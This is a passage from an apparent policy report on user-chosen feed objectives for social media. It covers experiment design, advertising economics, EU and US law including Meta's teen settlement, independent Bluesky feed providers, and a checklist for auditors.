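A platform could study creators' responses by changing the ranking for whole regions or language communities, so that most of a creator's audience has the same ranking. This takes far more people than assigning rankings individually, because neighbours share the same local news, schools and weather. Suppose a test covers 40,000 people in 20 regions, and differences between regions account for just 1% of the variation in learning. The test is about as informative as one that assigns rankings individually to 1,900 people.

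Users also affect one another. People who become less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, which improves the feeds of their friends, including those in the control group. The recommender can also spread effects between groups. In the sleep-reminder campaign, it learned from everyone's behaviour, so the boosted group's clicks may have changed recommendations for the others. Luo and colleagues argue that this would make the measured effect too small, since both groups would move in the same direction. The problem was probably limited because only 10% of users received the boost, but it would grow if half the platform joined a test.

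Finally, people who use controls are unusual, and so are people who volunteer for studies. The Challenge's participants, for example, made up fewer than 4% of the people who took its screening survey. A trial among people who have already chosen learning can show whether the setting works for them, but not what would happen to everyone else.

A platform can estimate the effect of offering the setting by showing an invitation to a random half of its users and comparing everyone in the two halves, including people who ignore it. Suppose 5% of the invited half turn learning on, nobody in the other half can, and average learning is 0.01 standard deviations higher in the invited half. If the invitation affects learning only through the setting, those 5% gained an average of 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.20 standard deviations. Luo and colleagues used the same method to estimate the effect of receiving a sleep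 reminder.

By the formula above, this design needs about 157,000 people per group to detect an average effect of 0.01, while a trial among people who have already chosen learning could detect their gain of 0.20 with 390 per group. A large platform can run both. The smaller trial should come first, because there is little point in promoting a learning feed that doesn't help the people who want it. If the platform later wants to turn learning on by default, it will need a third test that turns it on for a random group of people who never asked for it.

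## Business incentives, legal duties and independent feed providers

A platform could run all these tests, find that its learning feed helps people, and still decide not to offer it. That decision depends largely on money. The law so far requires much less than letting users choose a feed's objective. On some networks, an independent provider can supply the feed instead.

### What a platform could lose and gain

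For a service funded by advertising, income is roughly:

advertising revenue = daily users × minutes per user × ads per minute × price per ad

Suppose people who choose learning spend 36 minutes a day in the app instead of 40. If nothing else changes, each of them brings in 10% less revenue, and the platform needs about 11% more daily users in this group to make up for it. That is a lot to expect from better retention, because it exceeds the long-term gain in daily users from using engagement ranking instead of a chronological feed, which Cunningham puts at between 1% and 9%.

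If only 2% of users chose learning, total revenue would fall by about 0.2%. That is a small share, but at a company with $200 billion a year in advertising sales it comes to $400 million a year, which is hard to justify for a setting that so few people use.

Viewing time may not fall. Engagement rose when Meta ranked Reels partly by predicted survey answers, and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge time spent went down on Facebook but up on X. Users who pick a calmer feed because they want to use the app less are a harder case for a platform. Cunningham cites a 2023 study in which filtering out the most toxic 7% of Facebook content cut the amount people consumed by 20%. Cunningham finds the result odd, because it implies that people gave up more than two posts for every one the filter removed, but even a much smaller effect would worry a company.

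However, Cunningham says executives would accept a substantial loss of engagement, and even a short-term loss of daily users, if someone could show with confidence that more people would use the platform in the long run. A team that wants to launch a learning feed therefore has a good argument if it can prove that the feed improves retention. This is hard to prove because such effects are small and slow to appear, and few people choose an objective.

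A learning feed could also help a platform keep its best creators. Social media depends on a lot of unpaid work by people who post because they enjoy it. Cunningham thinks that Facebook drove many good creators to other platforms, especially by letting copied posts spread, and that paying creators to return often backfired by attracting people mainly interested in the money. Someone who makes careful tutorials would have more reason to stay if a learning feed gave them a steady audience. This benefit wouldn't show up in a test that changes the feed for only a few users.

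Trust is the vaguest part of the business case. Use of Threads rose after people made Dear Algo requests, but that comparison can't show that giving them control caused the rise.

### Why topics are easier to offer than objectives

When a user adds painting to their interests, the platform can predict their clicks better, and it still ranks painting videos by expected engagement. When a user lowers the weight on engagement itself, the platform has to show them posts that it expects them to engage with less. This would appear as a loss in a launch test, even though the user asked for it. A company could avoid the problem by leaving these users out of its engagement targets and judging the setting by whether they got what they chose.

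Topics also require less judgement. Most people agree on what counts as a painting video, but to run a learning feed, a platform has to decide which posts are accurate enough to teach people something. If it leaves out a popular politician's claims about vaccines, people will accuse it of bias. Facebook has worried about such accusations for years. After critics attacked its use of human judgement to choose "trending" topics in 2016, it shut down many projects that relied on such judgement, according to Cunningham. In 2020 its feed engineers were told to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to refer only to what users prefer.

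The same nervousness could make user-chosen objectives attractive to platforms. Cunningham writes that platforms want to be rid of bad content but don't want to be blamed for removing it. If a user asks for fewer insults, the platform can demote insults at the user's request rather than on its own authority. Platforms also spend money on things that do little for retention when they care enough about them or face enough outside pressure. For example, they often spend around 5% of their total costs on content moderation, although its effect on retention is typically 0.1% or less.

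A company might also offer a control that few people use and that hardly changes the feed, and still get most of the good publicity at almost no cost. Laws that require a control therefore need to specify what it must do.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has two articles on recommender controls. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 27 Recommender system transparency*, requires online platforms in general to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options for changing those parameters. The explanation must include the criteria that matter most in deciding what a person sees.

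The law firm Freshfields points out that platforms don't have to list every parameter or say how they weight each one. A platform could therefore comply by writing that replies and likes affect the ranking. A user who read this couldn't tell that a lower weight on replies would move the bicycle repair guide above the political provocation.

If a platform offers several options, Article 27 also requires it to give users an easily accessible way to select one and change it at any time, as DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* explains. Article 27 doesn't require a platform to create these options.

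Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must provide at least one option that isn't based on profiling for each of their recommender systems, according to the text in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*.

| What a user might want | Does the Act guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| To know the main ranking criteria | Yes |
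| To know the weight on each signal | No |
| To switch between options the platform offers | Yes |
| A feed that doesn't profile them | Yes, on very large platforms |
| To choose learning or calm as the feed's purpose | No |
| To set how much that purpose counts against engagement | No |

EU data protection law defines profiling as automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests or behaviour. Platforms usually meet Article 38 with a chronological feed, but they could probably also meet it with a feed that ranks public posts by a learning score that is the same for everyone. Adding a prediction of what each viewer will click on would make that feed depend on profiling. A ranking that mixes a chosen objective with personal predictions therefore can't serve as the non-profiling option that Article 38 guarantees.

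Offering a non-profiled feed may not help many people. The chronological option has been available in the EU for years without measurable evidence that it makes young people more satisfied or improves their well-being, according to *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, a statement from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research institute at Georgetown University. The option could still help some of those who choose it, since a benefit to a few users would barely change the average. But the experiments with chronological feeds also give little reason to expect a large gain.

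Courts have begun to decide how such an option must work. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when they restart the app or move to another section, and to make the choice easy to reach from the home page and Reels. The court set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The ruling was interim, and Meta said it would appeal. The order helps a user's choice of feed persist, but it doesn't give users a say in what either feed optimizes for.

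The Act can also apply to the default feed. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those from the design of their recommender systems (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Independent auditors must check their compliance every year. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. TikTok can respond before any final decision, and the preliminary finding doesn't oblige it to change anything yet.

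The Commission has also been planning a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law. Its 2025 consultation covered addictive features and unfair personalisation, so the law could in principle go further than the Digital Services Act and require platforms to let users choose the objective.

### Meta's settlement over teenagers

The biggest recent change in the United States was Meta's August 2026 settlement of claims that Facebook and Instagram harm young users. The attorneys general of every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas brought the claims, together with those of the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay up to about $17 billion (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that a federal judge approved the deal with the 29 states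 in the trial on the day the parties announced it.

The table combines the terms in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) with details from Fortune (2026) and Meta.

| Feature for users under 18 | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across both apps | A parent |
| Use between midnight and 6 a.m. | Blocked | A parent |
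| Prompts | After every 15 minutes of continuous use | – |
| Feed | Personalised | The teenager, or a parent |

The time limits apply unless a parent lifts them, but the personalised feed stays on unless somebody turns it off. Meta only has to remind teenagers four times a year that they can choose a feed without personalisation. The Knight-Georgetown Institute criticises this difference in defaults, because Meta's internal data showed that fewer than 2% of young people used some of its safety tools and that parents supervised fewer than 1% of young American users' accounts. The non-personalised feed also removes too much, because a teenager who wants to learn can only choose between a feed that predicts engagement and one that ignores their interests altogether.

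The time limit may still reduce how much viewing time Meta would lose by providing a better feed. If a learning feed cut use by 20%, a teenager who would otherwise spend three hours a day on Instagram would want two hours and 24 minutes. That is still over the limit, so Meta would lose no viewing time. For a teenager who spends 90 minutes a day, Meta would lose 18 minutes. The limit therefore weakens the business objection for the heaviest users, at least where parents leave it in place.

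Under the deal, Meta will hold back about $5.3 billion until Google and TikTok introduce similar limits, according to the Washington think tank AEI. If other platforms agree, the daily limit for Meta's teenage users falls to one hour and the night block lengthens to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta has publicly called on TikTok and YouTube to follow it, even though it would then have to pay the withheld money and would lose more viewing time. Fortune interpreted the deal as a way to constrain those two competitors.

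In the 2020 experiments, people given a chronological feed on Instagram spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. A company that improves its feed alone risks losing users to a rival with a more compulsive feed, but a rule that binds all companies removes much of that risk. The same reasoning applies to user-chosen objectives and is probably the best business argument for requiring them by law.

The settlement lasts five years, or up to ten if the other companies accept stricter limits. It doesn't cover New Mexico, which won separate judgments of more than $900 million that Meta is challenging. The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, which could apply if the company advertises a control that has very little effect.

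### State laws and free speech

Some states have tried to restrict personalised feeds directly. California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both passed in 2024, generally require a parent's consent before a platform can give a minor a feed based on the minor's personal data. Like the EU's rules, these laws regulate a feed's use of personal data, not its purpose.

Meta (2025) challenged the California law in court, arguing that its restrictions on personalised feeds violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because Meta's apps let billions of people share ideas and discuss politics, health and social issues. Earlier that year, a federal appeals court had refused to block the feed restrictions as a whole but had blocked a rule on hiding like counts, saying there were less restrictive ways to protect young people's mental health.

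Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, argues that the settlement lets states get around such rulings. It makes Meta hide like counts from teenagers by default, which the court had stopped California from requiring by law. Kosseff calls the deal "jawboning", meaning that officials pressure a company to restrict speech that they couldn't restrict themselves. According to the agreement, Meta signed it freely, but Meta had warned that losing the case could cost it up to $1.4 trillion. Kosseff adds that a company can't give up its users' rights for them.

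This objection is stronger for some terms than for others. The settlement requires Meta to show teenagers less content about subjects such as gambling and "risky stunts", which limits what they can see, and to check users' ages, which could make it harder for adults to speak anonymously. An optional feed without personalisation removes no posts and leaves the decision to the teenager or a parent. Supporters of the deal also have a reasonable case for the limits on use. Jackson quotes a lawyer at the child safety group Common Sense Media who considers the deal imperfect but says it contains many of the protections the group has fought for.

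A law requiring platforms to offer a choice of objective would probably face a challenge too. In 2024 the Supreme Court found that a platform's choices about content "give the feed a particular expressive quality", as Kosseff notes. A company could argue that such a law forces it to rank posts by a standard it rejects. The state could reply that users, not the government, would choose the standard. The Court also said it was not ruling on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards set by the platform. A company that describes its ranking as a neutral reflection of clicks may therefore have a weaker claim than one that uses many quality scores.

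The state's position would be weakest if the law also defined which posts count as educational. A law could avoid this by requiring platforms to accept rankings from outside providers and letting users decide whose definition to trust. Platforms might also object to carrying those rankings, but neither they nor the state would have to judge what is educational.

### How an outsider can supply a feed

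Bluesky already lets anyone create a feed for its users. Greenwood and Garg's *Paper Skygest* describes how this works. A user finds a feed through friends or a search and pins it to the bar at the top of the app. Each time the user opens the feed, Bluesky sends their identifier to the provider's server, which returns a ranked list of posts for Bluesky to display. Bluesky doesn't restrict how the provider chooses the list, and the user can swipe to another feed at any time.

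Greenwood and Garg, researchers at Cornell Tech, built Paper Skygest, a Bluesky feed that shows each user posts about academic papers by accounts they follow. Its server monitors Bluesky's public stream of posts and keeps those that link to a site that hosts research papers or contain at least three keywords typical of announcements of new papers. At regular intervals, it prepares a list for each user, with the newest posts first, so that it is ready when the user opens the feed.

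The researchers' analysis covers the feed from its launch in March 2025 to mid-September and includes the 3,241 people who used it enough to qualify.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average users per day | 1,025 |
| Average users per week | 1,610 |
| Users on at least five days in an average week | 810 |
| Total uses | 1,073,812 |

About half of Paper Skygest's users each week opened the feed on at least five days. The analysis excluded anyone who made fewer than five visits, and roughly half of the people it included had more or less stopped using the feed after the first week. Among those who continued, use after 16 weeks was only slightly lower than in the second week. This suggests that such a feed suits a small minority very well. Paper Skygest reached about one in a thousand of Bluesky's daily users, who numbered more than a million at the time.

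People interacted with more posts about research after they began using the feed. The researchers didn't assign the feed at random, so some users may have adopted it because they were already becoming more interested in research.

Paper Skygest filters posts for a purpose but doesn't predict engagement. An independent provider can combine purpose-based filtering with engagement prediction on Bluesky, as MySky does, because likes and follows are public. This couldn't easily be done for Facebook, which keeps most of its behavioural data private. An independent provider would need the company's cooperation or a law requiring it.

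Most people who want their own feed can't run a server. Greenwood and Garg report that Graze, a service for building feeds without code, hosts thousands of feeds, many with tens of thousands of users. They note that tools like this work for feeds that show everyone the same posts, but that personalised feeds are much harder to build. Someone could use Graze to make a good feed about bicycle repair, but a feed that helps each person learn about their own interests would take more work.

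### Who pays for an independent feed

Paper Skygest is free for Bluesky users because it is a university research project. That works for a small feed, but grants end and researchers leave for other work. Graze has raised money from investors and lets feed creators sell sponsored posts.

A provider's costs depend heavily on whether it scores each post once for everyone or separately for each user. Suppose a language model costs $50 per million judgements. A provider that scores a million new posts a day, once each, pays $50 a day, or about $18,000 a year, however many people use the feed. Judging 300 candidates a day separately for each of 50,000 users takes 15 million judgements, which cost $750 a day, or about $274,000 a year ($5.50 per user). A provider with little money should therefore use shared scores, or a cheaper model that imitates the language model, and reserve individual judgements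 for unusual requests.

Each source of income also affects the ranking. Subscriptions give the provider a good reason to satisfy the people who pay, but most users expect feeds to be free. A provider funded by sponsored posts earns more when people scroll longer, which is the incentive users were trying to escape. Users can leave an independent feed with a single swipe, so a provider that fills a learning feed with gossip should lose some of them. This may not protect users enough, because gossip can keep people in an independent feed as easily as in a platform's own.

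Platforms could share part of their advertising income with the providers of the feeds people use. To avoid rewarding longer sessions, they could pay a fixed amount for each person who deliberately keeps a feed from one month to the next. A platform would be unlikely to volunteer to pay a provider that reduces viewing time, so the law would probably have to require it.

### Objections to independent feeds

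Privacy is the most serious objection. Bluesky tells feed providers which users open their feeds and when. If a feed is about recovering from an addiction, the visit alone reveals something sensitive. On a network with private posts, a provider might also receive information about a user's friends, who never agreed to share it.

This risk would be lower if the provider published a learning score for each public post and the platform combined it with its own engagement predictions for users who chose that provider. The provider would never learn who was reading, and the platform wouldn't have to share any behavioural data. The platform would still know which scores each person had chosen. It could also weaken the provider's influence by changing the scale of its own predictions, so an auditor would have to check how it combined the provider's scores with its predictions.

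Few people use independent feeds, as with other controls, and an outsider can't put its feed in front of everyone who opens the app. DiResta and Kramer point out that default settings are powerful. An independent feed is still useful to the people who keep it, and a platform could offer a short list of providers when people sign up. Given the low usage numbers, though, competition from outsiders seems unlikely to change the default feeds on large platforms quickly.

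People may also choose feeds that only confirm what they believe. Paper Skygest, for instance, shows only posts from accounts the user already follows. This does little harm for new research, but a political feed built the same way could hide opponents' posts almost completely. Defenders of user-chosen feeds can answer that ranking by engagement isn't neutral either, since the experiment on X's feed shifted people's views. They can also point out that users can swipe between several feeds, which gives them more variety than a single ranking would. Neither reply helps someone who uses only one extreme feed.

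A provider could show how much of its feed comes from unfamiliar accounts and let users raise that share. The platform should still enforce its rules on prohibited posts in every feed. Bluesky can do this easily because providers return only references to posts and Bluesky supplies the posts themselves, so a provider can't restore a post that Bluesky has removed.

### A checklist for regulators and auditors

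Someone has to check that the controls work, whoever supplies the feed. Under the settlement, an independent auditor sets or approves the measures of Meta's compliance. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that these measures should test whether changes work in practice, not just whether Meta has made them. Confirming that a menu includes a "learning" option, for example, does not show that the option works.

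Outsiders can test some aspects of a control with their own accounts, including whether a choice lasts and whether lingering on unwanted posts brings them back. Testing other aspects requires access to the platform's systems. To see how much a choice affects the feed, for example, the platform can build the same person's feed twice at the same moment, once with the choice and once without. If 19 of the first 20 posts are the same, the setting has little effect. The platform should repeat retrieval as well as ranking, because otherwise both versions will lack any suitable posts that the first retrieval missed.

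The auditor should set pass marks before seeing any results. The auditor should also fail any setting that resets itself or leaves the feed unchanged, even if it is easy to find, because it doesn't give users real control.

| What to check | How to test it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Ask ordinary users to find and change the setting, starting from the feed | Many of them give up |
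| Persistence | Restart and update the app, switch sections, and return after 30 days | The default feed comes back |
| Effect | Build the same feed with and without the choice | The first 20 posts hardly change |
| Supply | Count suitable items among the candidates before ranking | The choice brings in no new ones |
| Benefit | Delay the setting for a random half of the people who want it, then compare outcomes | Objective scores rise but users are no better off |
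| Resistance to old habits | Have test accounts linger on posts the setting should reduce | Those posts soon return |
| Stability | Compare average objective scores before and after each major ranking update | Scores fall for users who changed nothing |
| Fairness | Repeat the tests by language and age group | The control works well only for some groups |
| Privacy | Trace where the platform stores and uses each choice | The choice reaches the advertising system |
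| No penalty | Compare the app's features and speed with the setting on and off | Users lose messages, search or other features |
| Use | Count how many people saw, tried and kept the setting | The company reports only how many people could have used it |
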